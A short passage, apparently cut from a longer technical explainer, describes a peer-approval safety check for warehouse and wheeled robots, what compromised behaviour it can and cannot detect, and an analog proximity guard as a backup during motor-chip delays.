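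This check covers the whole control program, so it can detect a robot that stays within its speed limit but moves to block another's path. It can't detect a false sensor reading, because the other robots use the same reading. It is also slower than a direct veto, since a compromised robot can misbehave until its approvals run out. Gandhi and colleagues built a prototype with wheeled robots, but the warehouse robots they also mention would travel 8 metres for every second that the motor chip waits. An analog proximity guard could prevent some collisions during that wait, if its sensor covered the right direction and its threshold allowed for the robot's speed.
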